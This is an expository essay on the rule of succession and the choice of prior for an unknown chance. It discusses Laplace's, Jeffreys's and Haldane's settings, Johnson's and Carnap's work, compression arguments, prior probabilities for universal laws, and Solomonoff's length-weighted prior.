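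Even if chances come first, treating them as equally likely is a further step. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, a blog post, discusses the principle that a reasoner who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to it. That principle doesn't determine how to divide credence among the possible chances when the actual one is unknown. A reasoner with no evidence could favour either high or low chances of a uranium sample decaying in the next hour without violating it. Requiring an even spread means assuming indifference again. Huemer can accept this, since he assumes indifference from the beginning and asks only where to apply it.

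A more serious problem is that the chance may have an explanation of its own. Suppose the light comes on only if two separate contacts inside the machine both close, each with its own unknown chance and independently of the other. These chances explain the chance of light, so the newcomer should treat them alike instead. The chance of light is their product, which leads to different predictions:

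| | Uniform prior on the chance of light | Uniform priors on the two contacts |
|---|---|---|
| First press | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| After one light | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| After ten lights | 11/12, or 0.92 | 121/144, or 0.84 |

Huemer raises this kind of problem himself, using the example of atoms and the particles inside them. He suggests that we apply indifference at the most basic level we are aware of and, when we discover a deeper level, change our credences to what they would have been if we had known about it all along. We can't make this change by applying Bayes's theorem, because the theorem cannot add possibilities that the reasoner had never considered.

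The newcomer doesn't know that there are contacts, so the suggestion does lead it to Laplace's rule. But this gives the rule a weaker status than Huemer's argument first seemed to. The rule is right only for a reasoner who thinks of a button as having a chance, with nothing underlying that chance. Opening the machine could change the answer even if nobody pressed the button again.

We also can't use explanation to choose between two measures of the same thing. A chance of 3/4 and odds of 3 to 1 are the same fact in different words, so neither explains the other. But treating equal ranges of odds as equally likely is different from treating equal ranges of chance as equally likely. Odds between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1 correspond to chances between 1/2 and 2/3, a range twice as wide as the chances between 2/3 and 3/4 that correspond to odds between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. Huemer accepts that his rule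 leaves some cases undecided.

### Avoiding the worst inaccuracy

Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, defends indifference by assuming that the purpose of credences is to be accurate, which means being high in what is true and low in what is false. He measures inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and the ideal one, which is 1 for the true possibility and 0 for the others, and adding up the squares. He combines this measure with Maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best.

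With N possibilities, equal credences have an inaccuracy of 1 − 1/N, whichever possibility is true. Any other credences give some possibility less than 1/N, and if that possibility is true, the inaccuracy is higher. Equal credences therefore have the lowest worst-case inaccuracy.

The argument is valid for any list of possibilities, so the choice between sequences and totals comes back. For the eight sequences of three presses, the inaccuracies are:

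| What happens | Equal credence for sequences | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three lights or three dark presses | 0.875 | 0.667 |
| Any mixture | 0.875 | 1 |

Laplace's rule does better than equal credence for sequences if the button is perfectly regular and worse if it isn't. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcome, so it favors equal credence for sequences. If we measure inaccuracy over the four totals instead, maximin favors Laplace's rule, which gives the totals equal credence. Its inaccuracy is then 0.75 in every case, while that of equal credence for sequences can reach 1.0625.

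In earlier work, Pettigrew chose between such lists by requiring a person to divide the possibilities as finely as their concepts allow and give each one equal credence. For the presses, the finest division is the set of possible sequences. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objected that such credences make learning from experience impossible, and that anyone who thinks we should be able to learn has reason to reject the extreme caution behind them.

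Pettigrew himself calls that caution "an extreme sort of risk aversion". Someone who followed Maximin with money would refuse a bet that pays a billion pounds if the sun rises tomorrow and costs one pound if it doesn't. A newcomer has no obvious reason to be so cautious about its credences. The argument also assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad. If wrongly expecting light is four times as bad as wrongly expecting darkness, the most cautious credence in light at the first press is 1/3 instead of 1/2.

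A less cautious rule gives some weight to the best case as well as the worst. Myrvold reports that this allows some learning, but not the kind we would expect. Suppose there are three presses and the best case has a weight of 1/4. The newcomer must then pick out a single sequence, give it a credence of 1/4 and give each of the other seven 3/28. If it picks LLL, its probability of a third light rises to 0.7 after two lights. But if the first press is dark, its probability of light is 1/2 for each of the remaining presses, even if the second produces a light. The rule also provides no reason to pick LLL instead of, say, LDD.

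Pettigrew has since changed his mind about the finest division. In a draft of his later book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021) considers his six-year-old godson, who knows only the names of the three candidates in an American presidential election. The boy could give each candidate a probability of 1/3. He could also give 1/2 to Joe winning and 1/2 to Joe losing, then divide the second half between Donald and Jo. Pettigrew no longer thinks that rationality requires one assignment over the other. He now allows different attitudes to the risk of error, which lead to different priors. In the published book, Pettigrew (2022) concludes that we have to permit priors that keep a reasoner from ever learning from experience, even if we dislike them, but that no reasoner has to adopt one.

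De Canson objects more generally to arguments from risk, including one by the philosopher Jon Williamson, who argued in 2010 that unequal credences can lead people into needlessly risky bets. These arguments show at most that a credence is safe to have, not that reasoning or observation gives us any grounds for it. The distinction matters for the newcomer because a credence's safety depends on what the newcomer might lose, while its probability for the eleventh press is supposed to depend on what it knows about the button.

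The newcomer can split its credence between the two columns of the first table. Suppose it gives credence 1/2 to p being exactly 1/2, which amounts to treating all sequences as equally likely, and spreads the other half evenly over all values of p. Ten lights in a row have probability 1/1024 on the first assumption and 1/11 on the second. After seeing them, the newcomer has a credence of about 0.99 in the second assumption, and its probability of another light is 0.912, close to Laplace's 0.917. If it had started with a credence of only 1/100 in the second assumption, its probability of another light would be about 0.70 after ten lights and 0.95 after twenty.

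## Setting how fast the first observations change the estimate

A newcomer who spreads its credence evenly over p starts at 1/2 and gives that starting value the weight of two trials. It could choose either number differently. In the general form of the rule, the probability of another success after s successes in n trials is

(s+a)/(n+a+b)

Here a and b are the numbers of imaginary successes and failures, which must be positive but need not be whole. Before any trial, the formula gives a/(a+b), the first-trial probability. The sum a+b is the prior weight. Laplace's rule sets both a and b to 1.

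The formula comes from a prior density proportional to

p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1)

Statisticians call this a beta prior, after the beta integral used to make its total probability 1. Observing s successes and n−s failures multiplies the density by p^s (1−p)^(n−s), so the posterior has the same form, with a+s in place of a and b+n−s in place of b. The average of p under a beta prior is a/(a+b), and substituting the new values of a and b gives the rule. A uniform prior on p², the chance of two lights in a row, is the beta prior with a = 2 and b = 1.

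Zabell (1984), in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, traces these priors to the actuary G. F. Hardy in 1889 and the mathematician W. A. Whitworth in 1897, who proposed them to express what a person already knows. By then, critics had attacked the principle of indifference for decades, and some of its defenders had resorted to arguing that experience roughly justified the uniform prior. If so, different experience would justify a different prior, and a reasoner without experience would have no basis for choosing one.

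The prior weight can also be read as an opinion about how consistently the button behaves. When a and b are equal, the probability that the second press matches the first is (a+1)/(2a+1). That is 2/3 for Laplace's rule, 0.505 for fifty imaginary lights and fifty imaginary dark presses, and 0.955 for a twentieth of each. A newcomer with a low prior weight therefore expects the button to do the same thing nearly every time, though the choice can look modest because real trials soon outweigh the prior.

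### Johnson's postulate and Carnap's continuum

Johnson arrived at a formula of this kind without putting a prior on p. His 1924 derivation had assumed equally likely totals, and Broad's review called it very good mathematics and "very bad probability". Johnson was not satisfied with that assumption either, and replaced it with a weaker one in a paper published in 1932, after his death. The new assumption was that the probability of an outcome at the next trial depends only on the number of trials so far and the number that had that outcome, not on how the rest were divided among the other outcomes. I. J. Good later named this assumption the sufficientness postulate.

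A small case shows how much follows from it. Suppose each press gives a red light, a green light or darkness, and write f(m) for the probability, after three presses, of an outcome that has occurred m times. (Johnson used the same f for every outcome.) The probabilities of the three outcomes must add up to 1 whatever the record was:

- all three results alike: f(3) + 2f(0) = 1
- two alike: f(2) + f(1) + f(0) = 1
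- all different: 3f(1) = 1

The last line gives f(1) = 1/3. The others then give f(2) = 2/3 − f(0) and f(3) = 1 − 2f(0), so each further appearance of an outcome adds the same amount, 1/3 − f(0). The same is true of longer records. If we change one past result from green to red, the postulate keeps the probability of darkness fixed, so the probability of red must rise by as much as the probability of green falls.

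Since f rises in equal steps, it can be written for t outcomes as

(n_i+k)/(n+kt)

where n_i is the number of times outcome i has occurred. Nothing so far prevents k from changing with the length of the record. Exchangeability does. Suppose the value is k after n trials and k′ after n+1. Red followed by green must be as probable as green followed by red, and after cancelling, this condition reduces to (n_1 − n_2)(k′ − k) = 0, where n_1 and n_2 count the reds and greens so far. Whenever those counts differ, k′ must equal k.

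Johnson's proof was a sketch with gaps, which Zabell fills. Besides the postulate, the theorem requires that the trials are exchangeable, that every possible sequence has a positive probability, and that there are at least three outcomes. A reasoner who treats the trials as independent meets all these conditions but is an exception, because its probabilities never change. For any other reasoner who meets them, k must be positive if the series is endless but can be negative if it is finite. For example, the earlier urn of twenty balls, half of them white, fits the formula with k = −10.

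With two outcomes the postulate adds no constraint, because the number of lights and the number of presses already determine the number of dark presses. Suppose the newcomer gives half its credence to p being exactly 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly between 0 and 1. After three presses with zero, one, two or three lights, its probability of another light is 0.30, 0.46, 0.54 or 0.70. These probabilities rise in unequal steps, so no value of k fits them, yet the newcomer's credences are exchangeable and satisfy the postulate. To reach the formula for light and darkness, the newcomer has to assume directly that the steps are equal. It could instead divide light into red and green, apply the theorem to three outcomes and add the probabilities of red and green, but the probability of light would then start at 2/3.

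Carnap published the same family in 1952 as a "continuum of inductive methods", apparently unaware of Johnson's earlier work. He indexed it by the prior weight, λ (lambda), which equals kt. When λ is 0, the reasoner predicts the observed share. Setting λ = t gives Laplace's rule, and as λ grows without limit, the reasoner stops learning, as under Carnap's c†. Zabell says that Carnap at first assumed both the postulate and the formula, until his collaborator John Kemeny showed that they are equivalent when there are more than two outcomes.

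Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, value the theorem because it justifies these priors without appealing to mathematical convenience or the principle of indifference. That is a real gain, but the postulate is also a strong assumption. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) points out that it makes information about other outcomes irrelevant. Seeing ten dim red lights might reasonably make a bright red light more likely than a buzz, but under the formula it reduces the probabilities of both in the same proportion. Johnson warned that his postulate would not suit "all sorts of working problems". A reasoner without experience who accepts the postulate also still has to choose k, which determines how fast the reasoner learns.

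### Three common settings

Most of the literature on a single unknown chance considers three values for a and b, and takes the two to be equal.

| Setting | No trials | One success | Ten successes in ten | None in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (1, 1) | 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| Jeffreys (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| Haldane (0, 0) | No answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Jeffreys's setting addresses the objection that a uniform prior depends on the scale used to express the chance. He started from Fisher information, which measures how much one trial reveals about an unknown quantity. For a trial with chance p, it is 1/(p(1−p)), which is smallest at p = 1/2 and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. Telling a chance of 0.01 from one of 0.02 therefore takes far fewer presses than telling 0.50 from 0.51. Jeffreys made the prior density proportional to the square root of the information,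 so that intervals of p get equal credence if their endpoints are equally easy to tell apart. The newcomer then gives about 6.4% of its credence to chances below 0.01 and about 0.64% to chances between 0.50 and 0.51.

Taking the square root makes the recipe independent of scale. Suppose the newcomer works with p² instead of p. This divides the Fisher information by the square of the rate at which p² changes with p, so it divides the square root of the information by the rate itself. A probability density converts from p to p² in the same way, so applying the recipe to either one gives the newcomer the same credences about the button. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) describe this invariance as a usual argument for the principle in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*.

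They also stress that Jeffreys always derives the prior from the probabilities of the possible observations, which depend on the plan of the experiment. If the newcomer plans a fixed number of presses, the recipe gives a = b = 1/2. If it plans to press until the first light, the recipe gives a = 0 and b = 1/2. If the first press then produces a light, the probability of another light is 3/4 under the first plan and 2/3 under the second, though the button did the same thing in both cases. It is hard to see how the newcomer's intentions could affect what the button will do.

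Jeffreys ties credence to how easily two chances can be told apart, which matters to someone designing an experiment. But invariance doesn't explain why a chance should be more probable because it is easier to distinguish from its neighbours. Any rule that ties credence to some feature of the experiment, whatever the scale, would also avoid the old paradox.

### When one trial settles the question

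Setting a and b to zero turns the rule into s/n, the observed share of successes. Statisticians usually name the corresponding prior after the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Its density is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), which has an infinite total, so it is not a set of credences in the ordinary sense. We can treat it as the limit of priors in which a and b both equal a tiny number ε. After one trial, a success, the estimate is then (1+ε)/(1+2ε), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

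Jaynes argued for this prior by imagining a large crowd whose members hold different opinions about whether a trial will succeed. They all receive the same new evidence, which by Bayes's theorem multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the factor is 3, someone at 1 to 1 moves to 3 to 1, and someone at 1 to 3 moves to 1 to 1. Jaynes calls the crowd completely ignorant if the evidence leaves the overall spread of opinions unchanged. That requires as many people between odds of 1 to 1 and 3 to 1 as between 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, and so on without end. Only the density 1/(p(1−p)) has this property for every possible factor. Jaynes then imagines the crowd merging into a single mind and takes the crowd's spread of opinions as that mind's prior on p.

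The merger is the weak step. Members of the crowd change their opinions when they receive evidence, but a button's chance does not change when someone watches it. A light multiplies the newcomer's credence in each value of p by that value, so its credences about p shift however ignorant it was. There is no obvious reason to model them on a crowd whose distribution stays fixed.

Jaynes's reading of Laplace's prior still holds despite this objection. Starting from Haldane's prior, (0, 0), one success and one failure lead to (1, 1), the uniform prior. On this view, Laplace's rule suits someone who already knows that both results are physically possible, while Haldane's prior suits someone who does not know that.

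In Jaynes's example, a chemist takes a small sample from an unlabelled jar of some compound, dissolves it in water, and concludes that the rest will dissolve too. Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 probability of dissolving. The chemist's confidence is reasonable, but it relies on long experience in chemistry of samples of one compound behaving alike. In an 1847 passage that Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, De Morgan explained that a strong belief in uniform laws, itself founded on long experience, makes the first instance of a new case count for as much as many instances would without that belief.

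Without that background, the inference looks reckless. Wagenmakers and colleagues also cite the Greek physician Galen, who argued in the second century that a single observation cannot show whether an effect occurs always, usually, half the time or rarely. If one patient recovers after taking a new medicine, it is possible that no other patient ever will.

Haldane's prior is too extreme even for the chemist. If a second sample failed to dissolve, Bayes's theorem would give no answer, as with the buzz that was not on the newcomer's list. A prior worth a hundredth of an imaginary trial on each side suits the chemist better. It gives a probability of 0.99 after one success and returns to 1/2 if the next sample fails. The newcomer has no grounds for a prior like that, because it has never seen two samples of anything behave alike.

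### The case from data compression

Engineers have found a different reason to add 1/2, which concerns the length of coded messages. Suppose the newcomer has to transmit the record of presses in as few bits as possible. A good code uses shorter strings for results it treats as more probable, so a result with predictive probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits. Ryabko (2008), in *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series*, explains that the number of extra bits the newcomer uses, compared with someone who knew the true chance, equals a standard measure of prediction error.

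The excess can be worked out exactly for simple records:

| Record | Excess with Laplace's rule | Excess when adding 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lights | 3.46 bits | 2.50 bits |
| 5 lights, 5 dark | 1.44 bits | 2.02 bits |
| 1,000 lights | 9.97 bits | 5.81 bits |
| 500 lights, 500 dark | 4.66 bits | 5.31 bits |

(The excess is measured against someone who knew the chance to be 1 in the first and third rows and 1/2 in the others.) Laplace's rule has a smaller excess on mixed records but a much larger one in its worst case. Ryabko gives the general result that, over n trials, the average excess is at most about log₂ n bits for Laplace's rule, and half of that, plus a constant, for adding 1/2. Krichevsky proved that no method can improve on the half, because any rule the newcomer uses will have an average excess about that large for some value of p. Adding 1/2 is known in this field as the Krichevsky–Trofimov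 rule.

This setting matches Jeffreys's for a reason. *Sequential Universal Modeling for Non-Binary Sequences with Constrained Distributions* (2020) cites José Bernardo's proof that, for long records, the best code's average excess is largest under Jeffreys's prior. A newcomer who prepares for the hardest distribution of chances therefore adopts that prior.

The best constant to add depends on the task, so it is not always 1/2. The same mathematician, his name now spelled Krichevskiy, showed in *Laplace's law of succession and universal encoding* (1998) that the best constant is about 0.50922 for predicting only the next result after a long record. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2026) studies the cases in between, where someone has already seen several sequences and must predict a whole new one. It finds that the best constant shifts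 with the number of earlier sequences.

The argument depends more on the standard of comparison than on the constant. If the newcomer minimised its worst total loss, instead of its worst excess over the loss of someone who knows the chance, it would give every sequence equal credence and never learn. Its loss would be exactly n bits on every record of n presses, and any other credences would increase the loss on some record. Learning is worthwhile under the comparison with someone who knows the chance, because a reasoner who fails to notice that a button is regular has a large excess on it. This standard is sensible for a file compressor, which has to handle whatever people store. It is less suited to deciding what the newcomer should believe about one button because, as with all arguments from caution, a safe credence need not be one the evidence supports.

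### How the prior fades

With enough trials the choice among these settings matters less and less, and it is easy to say how much less. The rule is a weighted average of the first-trial probability and the observed share, in which the first-trial probability has the weight (a+b)/(n+a+b). Subtracting the observed share from that average leaves

(a+b)/(n+a+b) × (a/(a+b) − s/n)

Both terms in the last bracket lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. The estimate therefore differs from the observed share by at most (a+b)/(n+a+b), whatever the results.

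When a and b are equal, the first-trial probability is 1/2, which is never more than 1/2 away from the observed share. The estimate after n presses therefore differs from the observed share by at most half of (a + b)/(n + a + b). Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 takes 49 presses with Jeffreys's setting (a = b = 1/2) and 98 with Laplace's (a = b = 1). It takes 4,900 for a newcomer who began by imagining fifty presses with a light and fifty without. Someone who has watched ten thousand presses can ignore the choice between Laplace's and Jeffreys's settings if an error of one part in ten thousand is harmless.

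### Events that have never happened

An error that small is not always harmless. If the light has never come on in n presses, Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 1/(n+2) and Jeffreys's setting gives 1/(2n+2). The difference between them goes to zero, but so do both estimates, and their ratio moves the other way:

| Dark presses, no lights | Laplace | Jeffreys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/22 | 1.83 |
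| 1,000 | 1/1,002 | 1/2,002 | 1.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,002 | 1/2,000,002 | 2.000 |

If a prior is equivalent to *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures, the estimated probability of success after *n* failures and no successes is *a*/(*n* + *a* + *b*). For large *n* this is close to *a*/*n*, so doubling *a* roughly doubles the estimate, however long the record grows. Haldane's prior sets *a* and *b* to zero, so its estimate is zero after the first failure and stays there as long as the failures continue.

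The choice of setting matters when weighing a rare harm. Suppose 1,000 patients have taken a new drug, none has died of it, and a million more are about to take it. A regulator who treats the patients as exchangeable and knows nothing else should expect about 1,000 deaths under Laplace's rule, about 500 under Jeffreys's setting, and none under Haldane's. A decision about the drug could easily depend on which figure the regulator accepts, though all three come from the same record.

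The two settings also give different probabilities over longer periods. After n trials without a success, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 1/2 that at least one will occur in the next n trials. Jeffreys's setting gives about 0.29, and both figures barely change as n grows. The seismologists who had seen ten years without an earthquake faced the same choice. Adding one imaginary earthquake, as Sevilla and Erdil did, gave a probability of 1/2 for another ten years without an earthquake, while adding half of one would have given 0.71.

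One success considerably narrows the gap between Laplace's estimate and Jeffreys's. After a single light in a long dark record, Laplace's is about a third higher, and after ten lights it is about 5% higher. The choice of a matters most for events on which there is no direct evidence.

An unbroken record can't settle the choice of a on its own, because it favours whichever setting the newcomer considered that makes a regular button most probable. Suppose the newcomer gives equal credence to Laplace's setting and Jeffreys's, then sees 1,000 dark presses. This record has a probability of 0.001 under Laplace's setting and 0.018 under Jeffreys's, so the newcomer comes to favour Jeffreys's by about 18 to 1. If the newcomer had also given equal credence to a setting of a hundredth of an imaginary trial on each side, that setting would have beaten Jeffreys's by 26 to 1, and it puts the probability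 of a light on the next press at only 1 in 100,000. The result therefore depends on the smallest setting the newcomer considered before the first press.

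## Giving laws without exceptions a positive probability

After an unbroken run of lights, Laplace's rule gives very different probabilities that the next press will work and that the button will always work. After ten lights, the newcomer gives an eleventh a probability of 11/12, but still gives zero probability to the law that the button always works. The same gap appears for long finite runs, where it can be measured.

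### How long a run should last

Under the uniform prior, n lights in n presses have a probability of 1/(n+1), and N lights in N presses have a probability of 1/(N+1). Every run of N lights begins with a run of n. Once n lights have appeared, the probability that the run reaches a total of N is therefore the second figure divided by the first:

(n+1)/(N+1)

| Length the run must reach | Probability after ten lights |
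|---|---|
| 11 | 0.917 |
| 21 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000011 |

As N grows without limit, the probability falls to zero. The newcomer becomes surer of the next light as the run goes on, but too slowly for the run to have a positive probability of lasting for ever. That would require the probabilities of darkness at each press, given that the run has lasted until then, to have a finite sum. Here they are 1/12 at the eleventh press, 1/13 at the twelfth, 1/14 at the thirteenth and so on, and their sum is infinite.

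De Morgan worked out the case of 100 instances examined and 1,000 remaining, in which the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being like the first hundred. Rathmanner and Hutter suppose that someone has seen 1,000 ravens out of a million, all black. The rule then gives a probability of about 0.1% that all million are black. Keynes reported a similar calculation by the German philosopher Bobek, who used Laplace's record of sunrises and put the probability that the sun rises every day for the next 4,000 years at no more than 2/3. Zabell corrects the figure to

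(1,826,213 + 1)/(3,287,183 + 1) ≈ 0.56

Broad drew attention to the problem in 1918, when he derived the formula for a finite urn. Zabell traces the complaint to the German philosopher J. J. Fries in 1842. Many critics thought the problem was fatal to any attempt to explain induction by probability.

The low figures come from the uniform prior, which gives p = 1 no credence. In the finite version of the rule, if the machine allows a million presses, the newcomer gives each possible total of lights, including a million, a credence of 1/1,000,001. It therefore starts out almost certain that the button will fail at least once. As Zabell says, it is hardly surprising that a hypothesis that starts out highly improbable remains so until most of the presses are over.

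Changing the prior weight doesn't solve the problem. With Jeffreys's setting of half an imaginary trial on each side, the probability of eleven more lights after ten is 0.69 instead of 0.5, but it still approaches zero as the further run gets longer. Every beta prior with positive a and b spreads probability over a continuous range, so each exact value, including 1, has probability zero.

### Accepting the result

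Price and De Morgan accepted that experience cannot make a universal law probable. De Morgan wrote in 1838 that no finite experience could show that the future will always match the past, or give "any probability for such a conclusion". He admitted in 1847 that the low probabilities are "at variance with all our notions", but attributed this to the other knowledge on which our notions rest.

Someone who accepts the result can still become confident that a law is nearly true. Rathmanner and Hutter call the claim that a law is nearly true a soft hypothesis. Under the uniform prior, the claim that the chance of a light is at least 0.99 starts with a credence of 0.01, which rises to about 0.10 after ten lights and to more than 0.9999 after a thousand. This is enough for many purposes, since a person who will press the button only a few more times does not need a law about all presses.

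Rathmanner and Hutter object that the sentence "this button always works" still has a meaning, so a reasoner must either give it some credence or exclude it from the language. Giving it zero credence means being certain that the button will eventually fail. This seems decisive against Price's position as he stated it. He wanted to deny that any number of sunrises could make us certain that the sun will always return, but his uniform prior makes the newcomer certain that one day it won't. To avoid being certain either way, the newcomer has to give the law a credence between 0 and 1.

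### Reserving a share for the law

Broad's paper prompted Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch to propose, in a series of papers between 1919 and 1923, setting aside part of the prior credence for the law itself and spreading the rest over other values of p. The economist Francis Edgeworth agreed in 1922 that pure induction achieves nothing "without some finite initial probability in favour of the generalisation".

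Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit Wrinch and Jeffreys with the idea, but find that Haldane took an important step in 1932 by writing down a prior that put a lump of credence on one value and spread the rest smoothly over others. His example was the primrose *Primula sinensis*, which has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size. Two genes chosen at random have a probability of 11/12 of lying on different chromosomes, in which case their expected rate of separation in the offspring is exactly 1/2. If they share a chromosome, the rate can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If the genes separate in 160 of 400 seedlings, the credence that the rate is exactly 1/2 falls from 11/12 to 0.028.

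Haldane could take his 11/12 from a count of chromosomes. The newcomer has nothing to count, so suppose that it gives the law a credence of 1/2 and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over p. If the law is true, n lights in n presses were certain. On the uniform prior they had a probability of 1/(n+1). Bayes's theorem gives the law a new credence of

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2)

This is the same fraction as in Laplace's rule, but it is now the probability that the button will never fail. For the next press, the newcomer averages over the two possibilities. The light is certain if the law is true and has Laplace's probability if it isn't:

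(n+1)/(n+2) + 1/(n+2) × (n+1)/(n+2) = (n+1)(n+3)/(n+2)²

Wagenmakers and colleagues call this Haldane's rule of succession. After ten lights it gives 143/144 for the eleventh, where Laplace's rule gives 11/12. The difference grows as the prediction covers more lights. For eleven further lights in a row, the newcomer's probability is 23/24, where Laplace's rule gives 1/2. The 23/24 is the sum of 11/12 from the law and half of the remaining 1/12 from the uniform prior.

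The probability of an exception at the next press is 1/(n+2)², a result that *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* also gives. It shrinks much faster than Laplace's 1/(n+2), and over all future presses it adds up to a finite number, as a law with positive probability requires. (Haldane's own general formula, for any starting credence in the law, omits a factor from the numerator. Wagenmakers and colleagues take this for a printing error.)

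If the eleventh press is dark, the law's probability drops to zero. From then on, the newcomer predicts as if it had started with only the uniform prior, so it gives light a probability of 11/13 at the twelfth press.

Wagenmakers and colleagues apply the idea to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A search published in 2014 had confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. They point out that each success supports the conjecture and also lowers the expected frequency of exceptions if it is false. Even if the conjecture were refuted, any particular unchecked number would still be very likely to obey it. But the search took the smallest numbers first, and the rule applies only if the checked and unchecked numbers are judged exchangeable. Anyone who thinks a number's size might affect whether it is the sum of two primes cannot make that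 judgement.

### Laws in both directions

Before the first press, Haldane's rule gives light a probability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The newcomer has no reason to expect light more than darkness, and the figure is above 1/2 only because the rule includes a law for light and none for darkness. The same bias appears if the first ten presses are all dark. The first dark press rules out the only law considered, so the newcomer falls back on Laplace's rule, which gives light a probability of 1/12 on the next press, although ten dark presses are just as regular as ten lights.

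Giving both laws a positive probability removes the bias. Suppose the newcomer gives 1/4 to a law that the light always comes on, 1/4 to a law that it never does, and 1/2 to the uniform prior. The probability of light on the first trial is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. If the light comes on in each of the first n trials, with n ≥ 1, the probability that it comes on again is 1 − 2/((n+2)(n+3)).

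| | Laplace | Haldane | Laws in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First press | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| After one light | 2/3 | 8/9 | 5/6 |
| After ten lights | 11/12 | 143/144 | 77/78 |
| Eleven more lights after ten | 1/2 | 23/24 | 12/13 |
| Law for light, after ten lights | 0 | 11/12 | 11/13 |
| Light after ten dark presses | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/78 |

Jeffreys answered Haldane in 1933 with a version for finite populations that gives "all", "none" and everything else a probability of one third each. For the button, it gives light an initial probability of 1/2. It agrees with Haldane's rule from the first light onwards, because that light rules out the law that the button never produces light and leaves two hypotheses that began with equal probabilities. Jeffreys later discussed how much probability each extreme should get. He thought a quarter was not unreasonable but somewhat too low, and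 suggested adding 1/(N+1) for a population of N. Robert and colleagues do not find his discussion entirely convincing.

The newcomer's position doesn't determine the law's starting probability either. Ten presses that all produce a light multiply the odds on the law, against the uniform prior, by 11, whatever they were at first. A newcomer who starts with a credence of 1/1,000 in the law needs 998 such presses to reach even odds. One who starts at 1/2 has assumed before the first press that a button is as likely as not to be perfectly regular. A reasoner who has never seen anything regular has no evidence for that assumption, though it may be a good one about buttons.

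The result also depends on what the newcomer expects if the law is false. Wagenmakers and colleagues also vary this part of the prior. Suppose the newcomer spreads the other half of its credence evenly over the chance of ten lights in a row, which favours high values of p. Ten lights are then less surprising without the law, so the law's probability rises to 2/3 instead of 11/12. The probability of an eleventh light is 62/63, a little lower than under Haldane's rule, so the prediction for the next press changes much less than the credence in the law.

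A reserved share also repairs Carnap's continuum, which gives every universal law a probability of zero in an endless series. From the 1960s, Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers weakened Johnson's postulate so that predictions could also depend on how many kinds of result have appeared. If the button has produced only red lights, the law that every result is red has a positive probability. A green light refutes that law but leaves a positive probability for the law that every result is red or green.

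### Which laws deserve a share

The laws "always" and "never" correspond to p = 1 and p = 0. Rathmanner and Hutter ask why only these two values should get positive credence. A chance of exactly 1/2 or 1/3, or perhaps 1/π, also seems a reasonable hypothesis. But there are too many values between 0 and 1 for the newcomer to give each a positive credence.

Some laws also don't correspond to any value of p. The light might come on at every other press, or come on for the first ten presses and never again. Infinitely many such laws fit any record. Jeffreys made this point with falling bodies. Someone who has measured a falling stone's position at several moments can add to Galileo's formula a term that equals zero at those moments and takes any values in between. The new formula fits the measurements equally well but gives different positions at other times.

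Jeffreys favored giving simpler laws higher prior probabilities. Robert and colleagues report that he suggested making the prior probability of a law of complexity m proportional to 2^(−m) or 1/m². Either series has a finite sum, so every level of complexity can have a positive probability. But he defined m only for laws expressed as differential equations, and he pointed out the difficulties with this definition himself.

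### Solomonoff's weighting by length

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a general measure in 1964. He treated a hypothesis as a computer program and its complexity as the program's length. The newcomer writes its record as a string of digits, with 1 for a light and 0 for darkness. It then imagines a universal computer, which can run any program, and feeds it a program chosen by tossing a coin for each binary digit. The tosses produce a particular program of length L with probability 2^(−L). The prior probability of a record is the probability that the output of a program chosen this way begins with that record.

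To predict the eleventh press, the newcomer compares the programs that print ten 1s and then another 1 with those that print ten 1s and then a 0. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the difference with two short programs. One repeats a single instruction to print the same digit for ever. The other has to count to ten before changing digit, which makes it longer. If the first took 10 binary digits and the second 20, the first would have 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the probability of an eleventh light would be 1,024/1,025. (The lengths are invented.)

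Rathmanner and Hutter show that the principle of indifference, applied to programs, leads to a strong preference for shorter, simpler ones. Suppose that all strings of 20 binary digits are equally probable as programs. A program that uses only the first 10 digits leaves the other 10 free, so it appears in 1,024 of the strings, while a program that uses all 20 appears in only one.

A record of daily sunrises is a string of 1s, which a very short program can produce, so this method soon gives another sunrise a probability close to 1. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) argues that the method avoids the zero-probability problem of Laplace's rule. The law that the sun rises every day has a positive probability from the start. If the shortest program for endless 1s takes K digits, the probabilities of a failure, added up over all future days, total at most about 0.69K.

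The same prior also covers buttons that obey no strict law. A computer can calculate Laplace's predictions, so they count as one more hypothesis with its own share of the prior probability. In the coding problem, Solomonoff's method needs at most a fixed number of bits more than Laplace's rule, however long the record. That number is about the length of a program for the rule.

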